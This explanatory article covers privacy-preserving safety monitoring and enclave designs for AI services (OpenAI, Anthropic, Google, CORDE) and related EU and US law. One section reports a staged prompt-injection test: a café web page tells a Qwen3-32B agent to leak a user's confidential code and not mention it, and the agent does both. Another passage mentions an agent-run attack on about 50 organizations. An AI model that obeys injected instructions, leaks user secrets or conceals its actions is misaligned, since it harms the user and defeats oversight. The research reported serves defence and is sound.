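Anthropic initially required business customers who wanted Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to accept 30 days of data retention, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular. On 19 August 2026, OpenAI previewed an alternative called Private Safety Processing.

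### What Private Safety Processing sends to OpenAI

The system compares related conversations, so somebody has to store them. In Zero Data Retention deployments, the conversations stay on infrastructure that the customer controls. In August, OpenAI was also developing an option to store them on OpenAI's machines, encrypted with keys that the customer controls and OpenAI's staff do not have.

| | The customer | OpenAI |
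|---|---|---|
| Stored conversations | Controls the storage or the keys | Automated systems read them; staff can't |
| When the system finds a risk | Receives the full alert | Receives the alert's category and severity |
| Afterwards | Can investigate, appeal and choose to share content | Can act against the account |

Control of the keys prevents an OpenAI engineer from opening the stored file, but OpenAI's software still has to read the text to judge it. The promise therefore depends mostly on how strict the limits are on what that software can send out.

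OpenAI published its promised technical white paper, *Private Safety Processing Overview*, on 22 September 2026. In *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) write that its central restriction is that each review can release only safety signals from a predefined, bounded set. They add that the total disclosed over many reviews remains an open issue.

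Images are an exception. US law requires OpenAI to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so the company keeps images that its classifiers flag as possible cases, and its staff review the whole image, even for customers with Zero Data Retention. Classifiers make mistakes, so a reviewer could see a parent's photograph of a child's rash that was meant for a doctor. An auditor would need to check what triggers this exception as carefully as the rest of the system.

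The Next Web reported that Private Safety Processing also does not cover the consumer versions of ChatGPT (Free, Go, Plus and Pro). Zero Data Retention never applied to them either. Private Safety Processing therefore does not protect Joan's own ChatGPT conversations. She would benefit from it only when using a service that an eligible business had built on OpenAI's models, such as an assistant run by her hospital.

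### Private Inference

Private Safety Processing concerns stored conversations and what OpenAI learns from them. OpenAI is developing Private Inference to protect prompts while the model processes them. It runs the model in enclaves that customers can check by remote attestation. Sam Altman announced on 25 November 2026 that OpenAI had begun testing it with a small group of customers. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, reports that the company first presented it on 29 September, still labels it an alpha and has not given a general release date.

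As with other enclave services, customers would still have to trust the machines' owner not to attack the hardware. The safety-review software would also have to run in an enclave, because protecting the model this way achieves little if a review program on an ordinary server later reads the same conversation.

The employee leading the project called the test a first step towards "private intelligence for everyone". For now it is for businesses only.

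### Five bits about a known person

Suppose a service sorts its alerts into eight categories, such as fraud, weapons and self-harm, and gives each alert one of four levels of severity. There are 32 possible alerts, so the content of one alert carries at most

log₂(8 × 4) = 5 bits

An alert that answers a yes-or-no question needs only one bit. A page of 2,500 characters takes up 20,000 bits at the usual eight bits per character. Restricting the alert to one bit is worthwhile because it then can't contain Joan's conversation, or even one sentence of it.

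But a single bit can reveal whether Joan has epilepsy. How much an alert reveals depends on what the recipient already knows. Suppose Joan owns a small business and is the only person who uses its account. At two in the morning, the operator receives an alert that flags the account for self-harm at the highest severity. The operator can get her name from the billing records and the time from the server's clock, so neither takes up any of the alert's five bits. The operator now has good reason to think that Joan was in crisis that night. The same alert about an account shared by 40,000 employees would reveal very little about any one of them, unless it included a user identifier.

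Information can also build up across alerts. Seven alerts can carry 35 bits, and a ten-digit phone number needs about 33. An operator that controlled the classifier could rig it to encode a phone number using only alerts from the approved set. Limiting each account to two alerts a month would cap the total at 120 bits a year per account, but an attacker who used up the allowance could then continue unobserved.

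False alarms are probably a bigger practical problem than secret codes. Suppose 100 of a million accounts belong to people planning serious harm, and the system catches 90 of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others. It would produce about 1,000 false alerts and 90 correct ones, so more than nine in ten alerts would be wrong. On an ordinary service, a reviewer could open Joan's chat and see that she had been asking about a character in a novel. OpenAI's staff can't do that under Private Safety Processing, so the mistake stands unless the customer corrects it.

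OpenAI lets customers share content if they want to appeal. This is sensible, but a business about to lose access to a model it depends on may not feel free to refuse to share it.

### Anthropic's version, and who the customer is

Two weeks after OpenAI's preview, Anthropic announced its own way to monitor conversations without storing them itself. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) describes a design in which prompts and responses stay in the customer's cloud account, encrypted with the customer's keys. Automated systems analyze a rolling window of this traffic for attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for signs that someone has stolen the customer's login details. Any flags go directly to the customer, whose staff investigate.

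The service was in public beta by late November. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that each flag is a "Safety Case" that contains no prompts or responses. Pogorelec also describes the kind of attack the service should catch. In an operation against about 50 organizations, an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

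Because the files are in the customer's account under this arrangement, the customer can change who has access and keep its own record of each time the monitoring software opens them. OpenAI's internal access logs don't give ChatGPT users this check. The customer's record would not show what the software did with the text after reading it.

Several details affect how much protection a particular business has:

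- Customers have to switch on storage in their own account, their own encryption keys and fully automated review separately. A company could truthfully say that it uses Enterprise Frontier Safeguards while having only one of the three.
- On Amazon Bedrock and in Google-managed deployments, the cloud company runs the safeguards, and the data stays in its environment. Anthropic then has less access, and Amazon or Google takes its place as the party to be kept out.
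- Anthropic has not published the length of the monitoring window, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out. If it were 30 days, an attacker who took one step every 31 days would never have two steps in view at once.

Help Net Security also notes that customers must now find staff to handle the alerts. A large bank has such a team, but a clinic with six employees may not, and its alerts could go unread.

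Joan has a different reason to be careful about the word "customer", which may refer to her employer. Both companies designed these systems to protect a business's data from the AI company. Suppose the museum where she works provides Claude under this arrangement, and she asks it how to request time off for an appointment with her neurologist. The conversation is stored in the museum's cloud account, and the museum decides who may read it. A reviewer at Anthropic would be a stranger to her, but her employer is the party she most wants to keep from learning about her epilepsy.

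If the customer were her hospital, the same design would suit her much better. The hospital already treats her and holds her records, so storing the conversation there would fit the norms under which she shared it.

### Counts instead of conversations

Some reports don't need to be about anyone in particular. Google's Recorder app for Pixel phones can summarize recordings, and its developers want to know what people use it for. They could find out by reading transcripts. Tandon, in *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use*, presents a system that is supposed to give Google's developers the answer without letting anyone there see a transcript:

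1. Phones encrypt the data and send it to enclaves that run a known set of programs. Google publishes the source code and makes the builds reproducible, which neither Apple nor Meta has yet done for its whole sealed system.
2. Inside the enclave, a language model called the "Data Expert" assigns each transcript to a category, such as a reminder or a business meeting.
3. The program counts the transcripts in each category. It caps how much one user can add to the counts, and then adds random noise.
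4. The enclave releases a category only if the result meets the conditions for anonymity. In Tandon's example, reminders and business meetings are common enough to report, but an encounter with aliens is not.

The noise gives each user differential privacy, whereas VaultGemma's guarantee covered single sequences of text. For discovering which categories exist, ε = 1, which means the odds can grow by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7, apart from any small extra allowance δ. If a colleague thinks there is a 50% chance that Joan keeps a spoken seizure diary, seeing the list of categories could raise that to at most about 73%, again leaving aside δ.

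Developers can give the Data Expert any prompt, but they get back only noisy counts. Each new question about the same recordings weakens the protection. Ten questions at ε = 1 each allow a worst case of ε = 10, a factor of about 22,000. The guarantee therefore requires a limit on the number of questions as well as noise in each answer.

The system is also fairly small, running a 4-billion-parameter model on ordinary processors and handling up to roughly 100,000 inputs per batch. Tandon expects enclaves on faster chips to make larger models practical. The noise protects only the output, so someone who broke into the enclave could read the transcripts. Tandon qualifies the secrecy of enclaves in a slide footnote about known attacks on current hardware.

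This is the most convincing of the reporting systems described here for product research. But it can't replace safety alerts, because it hides what any one person contributed, and an alert about Joan's account is useful only if it depends on what she wrote. An operator that wants to find one dangerous user or investigate a single bad answer has to accept a report about one user.

### CORDE: confine or declare

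Shiina and colleagues at Acompany accept that some personal data will have to leave a sealed service. Safety alerts and fault reports account for some of it, but AI agents send out far more. When an agent searches the web, books a hotel or fetches a page, the request goes to somebody outside the enclave and may contain private details. Meta's Incognito Chat deals with this by limiting the length and number of search queries, but that would not work for an agent that has to fill in forms.

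Their system, CORDE, follows a principle they call "confine or declare". Anything derived from a user's data stays in the enclave by default. The system may send it to the operator or a third party only after recording the exact contents, the recipient and the reason where the user can read them. Derived data includes summaries, search queries and diagnostic reports, and would include even a five-bit alert.

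Suppose Joan asks an agent to find a hotel near her neurologist's hospital. The software that runs the agent labels everything that comes from her request as hers. Before it contacts a booking site, it sends a declaration of the message's exact contents and recipient to a separate log service, which runs in its own enclave. The software sends the message as declared only after the log service confirms that it has added the declaration to Joan's records.

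The programming language enforces much of this. CORDE's developers wrote the agent software in Rust, whose compiler can reject a program that tries to pass undeclared data to an outside connection. A second tool checks the code and the libraries it uses for other ways data could leave, such as being written to a file. It checked the test program in less than eight minutes. These checks don't cover some parts, including the software that runs the language model, so a reviewer still has to examine those.

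### Two honest logs can hide a disclosure

Keeping two logs, a trick that also threatens Apple's record of software releases, is harder to detect here. A dishonest operator could send all declarations to one copy of the log service and let Joan read a second, empty copy. Both copies would pass remote attestation, and Joan has nobody to compare logs with because her declarations are private.

CORDE solves this by giving each log an identity. When the log service starts, it creates a pair of cryptographic keys and keeps the private one inside the enclave. Before Joan sends anything, her device checks that the AI service is tied to a log with a particular public key. When she later reads her declarations, the device checks that the same log signed them.

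The log also numbers each user's declarations in order. If Joan's latest is number 57, her device must receive all 57 before it accepts the list as complete. She includes a fresh random number in her request, so the operator can't replay an old answer from when there were only 40.

Saved conversations could reopen the gap, because an operator might load Joan's encrypted history into another copy of the AI service, tied to a different log, while she is asleep. CORDE therefore leaves the key to her history with the log service, which releases it only to approved AI software tied to the original log. This would partly solve the problem Meta would face if Incognito Chat began to save histories, since the operator could not by itself give the key to a program of its choosing. Someone still has to decide what happens when the approved software changes, and Tetali lists software updates among the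 challenges for these designs.

### An agent leaks a secret and does not mention it

Shiina and colleagues staged a leak with invented data. A user told an agent a confidential reference code, asked it not to send the code to any outside service, and then asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained an instruction to put the code into a web request and not mention it. The agent, which ran on Qwen3-32B, sent the code, although it had been instructed to treat web pages as untrusted. It answered that the café was open from 7 AM to 7 PM and didn't mention the request.

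CORDE did not prevent the leak and is not meant to. But before the request went out, the system recorded a declaration containing the full web address, including the code. The user sent the operator a short complaint with the code blacked out, and the operator had a second agent investigate the saved conversation inside the enclave. That agent identified the instruction on the web page as the cause and left the code out of its report. The report was itself a disclosure to the operator, so the system declared it too.

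This is good evidence that an operator can diagnose a failure without seeing the secret involved. It is weaker evidence that users would discover the leak, because a program, rather than a person, retrieved the declaration and wrote the complaint in the user's name. The reason given in the declaration, "execute the model-selected external tool", would not have helped a user notice the leak either, since it would describe every tool request the agent made, harmful or not.

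### What the declarations cost

To measure the delay, Shiina and colleagues ran 723 tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents use imitations of services such as Amazon and Spotify.

| | Without declarations | With CORDE |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 153.66 seconds | 154.34 seconds |
| Tool requests per task | 18.54 | 18.54 |
| Tasks completed successfully | 13.28% | 13.28% |

The declarations added 0.44% to the average time. All 13,402 tool requests that the outside servers received matched a declaration exactly. The two versions behaved identically, so the low success rate was due to the model and the agent software.

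Speed doesn't seem to be a serious objection to the idea. The comparison system already ran in an enclave, so the 0.44% is the time added by the declarations alone. The figure is small partly because the tasks were slow. Declarations took about 0.8 seconds per task, so if a faster model finished the same work in 15 seconds, they would add about 5%, which most people would still accept. One group of three log servers could handle about 877 declarations a second, enough for roughly 7,300 such tasks at once, and an operator could add more groups.

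### What CORDE assumes about the operator

CORDE's security model assumes that the operator may try to read private data if users wouldn't notice, but will hold back if they would see a suspicious record or an error message, because it wants to keep their trust. This assumption is often realistic for a large company with a reputation to lose, but less so for a company that is about to go bankrupt or is acting under a government's orders.

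The assumption matters most where the records are hard to interpret. An operator could declare a block of encrypted text that only it can decrypt, or hide a message in the wording of an ordinary-looking report. Shiina and colleagues assume that it won't, because the record would remain available for later scrutiny, "even if users do not recognize the encoding". But a careful operator might well take the risk if it expected nobody to recognize the message.

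The operator could also destroy the log. If enough of the log's servers crash together, the declarations become unreadable and a new log starts with a new identity. Joan would get an error instead of a false record, but she could not tell whether the crash was an accident or a cover-up. Shiina and colleagues make the operator responsible for keeping the records available, but one failure in five years would look like bad luck, even if it came the day after an improper disclosure.

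The design also assumes that the operator can't pose as Joan. Sending an answer to the user who asked for it doesn't count as a disclosure, so someone who could log in as Joan could read her history without creating a declaration. Many operators run their own login systems and can reset passwords. A service based on CORDE would need to identify users in a way the operator can't override.

Finally, Shiina and colleagues assume the enclave hardware is secure. In the TEE.fail experiments, researchers with physical access took a program's signing keys from an AMD enclave. CORDE's test system used AMD enclaves for both the AI service and the log, and anyone who obtained the log's private key could sign a false history for Joan. The test system ran in Microsoft's cloud, so the AI company would have needed Microsoft's help or a way into its buildings to reach the machines.

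### Who will read the declarations?

At the rate in the AppWorld test, someone who gives an agent ten tasks a day would accumulate about 185 declarations a day, or 68,000 a year. Nobody will read them all, and most people will probably never look at any of them.

Joan's phone could search the records for her. A simple program could flag any declaration that contains the word "epilepsy" or her employer's name. It would miss hints, such as a request for a hotel refrigerator to store her medicine, though a small language model on the phone might detect some of them. She could also pass the records to an organization she trusts, which could use the signatures to check that they are genuine and complete.

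The records can deter an operator even if only some users look for them. If one user in a hundred checks carefully and the operator improperly takes data from 500 users chosen at random, the chance that none of them notices is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. If it takes data only from Joan, the chance that she doesn't notice is 99%. The declarations therefore discourage mass collection much more than spying on one person.

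The declarations also go to the account holder, who may not be the person the data is about. If Joan's brother asks an agent what to do about her seizures, and the agent puts her name in a search query, he can inspect the declaration but Joan can't.

If Joan could read safety alerts about her account, she could dispute wrong ones. But a criminal with the same access could learn which requests trigger an alert and when to stop. An operator might want to delay showing alerts to users for this reason, though during the delay it would hold a report about Joan that she couldn't see. Private Safety Processing avoids some of this problem by sending the full alert to the business customer, which may not be the person who typed the message.

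A declaration can't undo a disclosure, because by the time Joan reads that an agent sent her diagnosis to a booking site, the site already has it. CORDE's developers considered making the agent wait for the user's acknowledgment before each disclosure, but decided against it because agents should be able to work while their users are offline. A service could still ask for approval in a few cases, such as disclosures that mention health.

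Joan would have the signed record as evidence. She could show it to a regulator, demand an investigation or leave the service. The mathematicians who suspected OpenAI of learning from their unpublished drafts had no such record. Under "confine or declare", copying their sessions out of the enclave for training would have counted as a disclosure to the operator, even with their names removed, because the data would still have been theirs. They could have checked the log for an entry.

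## What the law requires of such a claim

An outsider who doubts a custodial promise can inspect whatever the company publishes. A regulator can also demand internal documents and test results, and can punish a company that misled people. However, governments can also use the law to make an operator break its promise.

### When a model counts as anonymous

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data, meaning information that relates to an identified or identifiable person, but not to anonymous information. If a trained model counts as anonymous, nobody can use the GDPR to have their data removed from its weights, so companies have a good reason to claim that their models are anonymous.

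In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, told the Irish regulator that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. A model is never anonymous if its developers designed it to provide information about people in its training data, for example by answering questions about a specific person. If an AI service trained a model on Joan's chats so that the model itself could recall her history, the model would not be anonymous, even if it reliably refused to discuss her with others.

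For other models, authorities decide case by case. For every person in the training data, the likelihood that someone extracts their personal data directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood that someone obtains it through queries, deliberately or by accident. The authority considers all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

This test is demanding and fits the extraction experiments well. It covers direct access to the weights, and the EDPB recognizes that controls on a model's output may do nothing against someone who has that access. It also protects each person, whereas VaultGemma's published guarantee covers each sequence of text and becomes meaningless for someone with 13 sequences. A company would need more than that guarantee to show that its model was anonymous for a heavy user.

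The EDPB doesn't give a number for "insignificant". It also lets authorities expect different levels of testing for a public model and for one that only employees can use. That makes sense when the risk comes from outsiders, but a custodial promise is also meant to keep employees out.

### The evidence a company must have ready

A company that claims anonymity has to be able to support the claim. Ideally, according to the EDPB, its records include:

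- the attacks it considered and the measures it took, for each source of training data
- an analysis of why the model should resist those attacks, including the ratio of training data to parameters
- reports on who tested the model, when, how and with what results
- any advice from its data protection officer, and what it told customers about the remaining risks

The tests should cover known attacks such as membership inference and the reconstruction of training data. The EDPB warns that passing them is evidence only that the model resists those attacks.

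If an authority can't confirm from this material that the company took effective measures, it can find that the company failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance. The authority doesn't have to extract anyone's data first. This helps people like the mathematicians who suspected OpenAI of learning from their drafts, because missing records would count against the company.

But an anonymous model is only part of what Joan needs, because a company could pass this test for its model's weights while its staff read her stored chats.

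### Hamburg's view that a model stores no personal data

Five months before the EDPB's opinion, *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), from Germany's Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection, took a very different position, arguing that language models contain no personal data. On this view, people can demand access to, or deletion of, what they typed and what the system answered, but have no such rights over the model itself.

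The argument is based on how a model splits text into tokens. The name "Mia Müller" might become "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", none of which refers to a person. Training then sets the model's weights, which are numbers that reflect how these fragments tend to follow one another. The Hamburg authority considers these numbers to be patterns of language. It contrasts them with the vehicle identification numbers and internet addresses that EU judges have treated as personal data, which serve to identify a particular thing or person. It also rejects a comparison with encryption, because no key can restore the full training data from the weights. Denmark's authority had reached a similar conclusion in 2023, likening a model to a statistical report.

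The Hamburg authority knew about extraction attacks but doubted that they changed the legal position. A model's output can match its training data by coincidence. An attacker needs expertise, time and access to the training data to confirm a match, and the attack may be illegal in Germany. Under European case law, means of identification that are illegal or take disproportionate effort do not count.

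These points are reasonable for a stranger, but the operator already has the weights, training data and engineers, so it can easily test for a particular sentence about Joan.

The authority could reply that its token argument doesn't depend on what anyone is able to do, because numbers that relate to nobody aren't personal data, but the same reasoning would seem to exclude a medical record on a hard disk. The disk stores "Joan has epilepsy" as ones and zeros, and the information about Joan is in their arrangement, not in any single digit. The EDPB similarly holds that information can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the link. Someone could also harm Joan by recovering that one sentence, without restoring the whole training set.

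*Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) also argues that models can be personal data. It cites research in which people changed specific facts in a model, which weakens Hamburg's claim that nobody can adjust the learned values selectively without endangering the whole model.

Courts in copyright cases have disagreed about whether a model contains the data used to train it. In November 2025 the High Court in London held that Stability AI's image model did not store copies of the pictures used to train it. A week later, the Munich Regional Court held that OpenAI's models did contain song lyrics they could reproduce. Neither ruling decides what counts as personal data. Germany's federal data protection regulator, the BfDI, had opened an inquiry that summer with its *Consultation on the data protection-compliant handling of personal data in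 AI models* (2025).

### Anonymous to whom?

On 4 September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that the same data can be personal for one organization and anonymous for another. *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection* (Chiara, 2025) analyzes the judgment. The court also held that the duty to tell people who will receive their data depends on what the collecting company knows when it collects the data. A company that knows whose chats it is collecting therefore still has this duty if it removes the names before sharing them. As Constantin points out, OpenAI can't escape the duty by arguing that its contractors can't tell who wrote a chat.

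The EDPB applied the ruling in a draft, the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). The public could comment on it until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). Several of its points bear on custodial promises:

- People who process data on a company's behalf are judged by what that company can do. If OpenAI can still identify the author of a chat, the chat is personal data in a contractor's hands too.
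- A company may have to consider rogue employees, the police and foreign intelligence agencies. The EDPB cautions against assuming that data are safe because someone has no motive to identify people.
- A ban in a contract does not count as a ban in law, because the parties can revise or ignore it. Contracts should only supplement technical measures.
- A company shouldn't call data "de-identified" if people are still identifiable.

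Distinguishing a person from others in a way that allows different treatment is enough to identify them without a name. A chat by someone who runs a museum's planetarium and has epilepsy could easily meet that test even after a filter has removed every name and date.

Sealing a service doesn't necessarily exempt its operator from the GDPR. The draft cites an earlier ruling that a company can share legal responsibility for data it has no access to if it helps decide why and how others process that data.

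### Zoom's encryption claims

Joan lives in the United States, which has no general federal counterpart to the GDPR. Companies there have more freedom in what they promise, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act if a promise is deceptive. It asks whether a statement is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

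The FTC's case against the video-meeting company Zoom concerned a claim very close to "we are unable to look". According to the complaint in *In the Matter of Zoom Video Communications, Inc.*, Zoom had advertised end-to-end encryption since at least June 2016. Users who hovered over a green padlock saw the message "Zoom is using an end to end encrypted connection." In a 2019 white paper, Zoom said that only participants with the key could decrypt a meeting. It made similar claims to health care providers, and people used the service for therapy sessions.

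Zoom's servers, some of them in China, held keys that would have let the company access meetings, except those held through a product that customers ran on their own servers. Zoom also used a shorter encryption key than it advertised and left some recordings unencrypted on its servers for up to 60 days. In April 2020, after outsiders began asking questions, Zoom apologized and acknowledged that it had not used "end-to-end" in the commonly accepted sense, but said it had never intended to deceive its customers.

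The FTC's encryption charge was based on Zoom's ability to access meetings. Zoom's promise was false as long as it held the keys, so the FTC did not need to show that an employee had watched a meeting.

Zoom settled in November 2020 without admitting or denying most of the allegations. The FTC's final order prohibits it from misrepresenting how it collects, uses, discloses or deletes personal information, or how far it protects that information from unauthorized access. Zoom also had to give employees only the access their jobs require, log that access, and confirm that all copies of data marked for deletion are gone within 31 days.

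An independent assessor must examine this security program every two years for 20 years. The FTC approves the assessor, who can't withhold documents from the agency by calling them trade secrets. No finding may rely mainly on statements from Zoom's management, and the assessor must state how many hours each team member worked. This is a much stronger check than a company's own access logs. But it doesn't help users directly, because the reports go to the FTC or stay on file until the agency asks for them.

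The order did not require Zoom to introduce end-to-end encryption. Ad Law Access' *Zoom Agrees to Settle FTC's Data Security Charges* (2020) notes that Zoom did not have to pay any money either. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement, arguing that it was too weak. If Zoom later violated the order, such as by making another false claim, the FTC could seek up to $43,280 per violation.

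If an AI company said it could not read chats while its staff could obtain the keys, its position would be much like Zoom's. Enclaves are a harder case. Meta says it "cannot access" the key to a user's request, although an owner willing to attack its own hardware might get it. The FTC could regard that possibility as a broken promise. Meta could answer that its white paper explains which attacks the design excludes, and the FTC would then have to consider how many users would read it.

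### Recent cases over AI

The FTC's recent AI cases have mostly concerned exaggerated marketing. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) counted three between April 2025 and February 2026, against Workado, Air AI and Growth Cave. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalized orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000 over false claims about "Active Listening", an AI marketing service. DLA Piper reported that the proposed orders also barred the firms from misrepresenting how they collect voice data and whether people have consented.

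The FTC's 2026 case against the dating service OkCupid and its owner, Match, concerns something closer to a custodial promise. OkCupid's policy limited whom it would share personal information with. According to ArentFox Schiff's *FTC's OkCupid/Match Case Signals Return to Section 5 Deception Complaints*, the FTC alleges that in September 2014 OkCupid nevertheless gave an outside company nearly three million users' photos, along with demographic and location data.

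The FTC has become less willing to act against AI products for what they can do. Mondaq's *The FTC enters new chapter in its approach to artificial intelligence* reports that the agency reopened and set aside its final order against Rytr, an AI writing assistant. A false claim that an AI cannot disclose personal profiles to its operators should still fall within the agency's current priorities, because it is a claim about how a product works.

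The FTC also warned in February 2024 that quietly and retroactively rewriting a privacy policy to accommodate AI could be deceptive, according to the Privacy + Security Academy's *FTC Privacy Enforcement in 2026 and Beyond* (2026). But a company that openly says its staff may read chats isn't deceiving anyone on that point, so deception law gives cautious companies a reason to promise less.

### Ordering a company to hand over what it cannot read

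A court can order a company to produce the records it has. OpenAI had to produce 20 million chats because it held them in readable form. If a company has only an encrypted file and the key is on Joan's phone, it can hand over the file, but nobody can read it without the key. If a sealed server has already deleted her conversation, there is nothing to produce. Similarly, US wiretap law requires phone companies to decrypt a customer's communications only if they supplied the encryption and have the information needed to undo it.

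A court might then order the company to start keeping readable records. When a judge told OpenAI to preserve deleted chats, OpenAI only had to stop deleting them. Meta would have to change its software to comply with the same order for Incognito Chat, because the current program is built not to save conversations.

US courts have not settled whether they can compel a company to write such software. In February 2016 a federal magistrate judge in California ordered Apple to help the FBI get into an iPhone used by one of the attackers in the San Bernardino shooting. Apple didn't have the passcode, so the FBI wanted it to write and sign a version of the phone's software that would remove the limit on wrong guesses and let a computer enter the guesses. At about 80 milliseconds per guess, trying all 10,000 four-digit codes would have taken less than 15 minutes.

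The government relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue orders needed to carry out their decisions. It argued that the request concerned one phone and that Apple could keep the software on its own premises. Apple estimated that the work would take six to ten employees two to four weeks. It argued that the Act did not let courts order this work, that forcing it to write code would violate its freedom of speech, and that other investigators would soon want the same tool. In a separate case in New York, another magistrate judge sided with Apple. The FBI then got into the California phone with outside help and dropped its request, so no higher court decided the question.

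British law is more explicit. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the government can issue a "technical capability notice" requiring a company to be able to remove encryption it has applied. A judicial commissioner must approve the notice, and the company may not reveal it without permission. The *Washington Post* reported in February 2025 that Britain had used this power to demand access to iCloud data that users anywhere in the world had protected with Apple's optional end-to-end encryption.

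Later that month Apple stopped offering the feature to new users in Britain and said existing users there would have to turn it off. It also challenged the demand before a tribunal, which refused to keep even the basic facts of the case secret. In August the US director of national intelligence said Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' data, but in October the *Financial Times* reported a new notice limited to British users.

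Apple said it had never built a back door, but British users still lost the protection. A government may therefore be able to defeat a technical limit by making it too difficult to offer.

Christakis and Swire expect similar pressure on sealed chatbots. Police may argue that chats have become evidence in investigations of violent threats, and that a company unable to read them can't report a dangerous user. But Christakis and Swire point out that investigators have many other sources, such as location records and cloud backups. For them, the question is whether the benefit to investigations justifies weakening privacy and security for everyone else. A company that can't read chats also has less to fear from lawsuits that depend on what it knew, though plaintiffs could still argue that it should have designed the service more safely.

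### What a transparency log would reveal

A sealed service with a transparency log makes some forms of secret compliance much harder:

| What a government orders | What users or researchers could see |
|---|---|
| A special server program for Joan | A new log entry; without one, her phone refuses to connect |
| A release for everyone that copies certain users' chats | A new entry, and the copying code if someone finds it |
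| A change to the phone app | Nothing in the server log |
| A device attached to a server's memory, or use of a stolen attestation key | Nothing |
| Records kept outside the enclave, such as safety alerts | Nothing |
| An end to the sealed service | The feature disappears |

The log would not show that a release resulted from a government order, and a secrecy rule could stop the operator from explaining the release. Researchers would have to find the change themselves, possibly after phones had begun to use the release.

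Changing the phone app is probably the easiest way around the log, because the operator writes the app too. The log protects Joan from a secret order only if outsiders can check the app as well.

### What sanctions add, and when they come too late

The law can apply to conduct that enclaves and logs don't control. A regulator can punish a company for attacking its own servers, which current hardware can't reliably prevent. Legal duties also cover the phone app, ordinary chats and human reviewers, and investigators can demand documents that no company would publish voluntarily. The law therefore gives senior managers a reason not to order access that technical limits might fail to block.

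But sanctions usually follow the harm. Zoom had made its encryption claims for more than four years before the settlement, and the OkCupid case came more than eleven years after the alleged transfer of photos. If Joan's employer learned about her epilepsy, a later fine would not make it secret again. Fines also deter a company less when it is running out of money. Character.AI had already collected users' conversations and was in bankruptcy proceedings when a coalition of 40 attorneys general asked for safeguards in any sale of its business or assets, as the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) records.

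The European duty to keep evidence can work earlier, because a company should have its tests and documents ready before anyone complains. An authority could ask for them before a service launches. If the authority waits for a complaint, Joan may already have told the service about her epilepsy.
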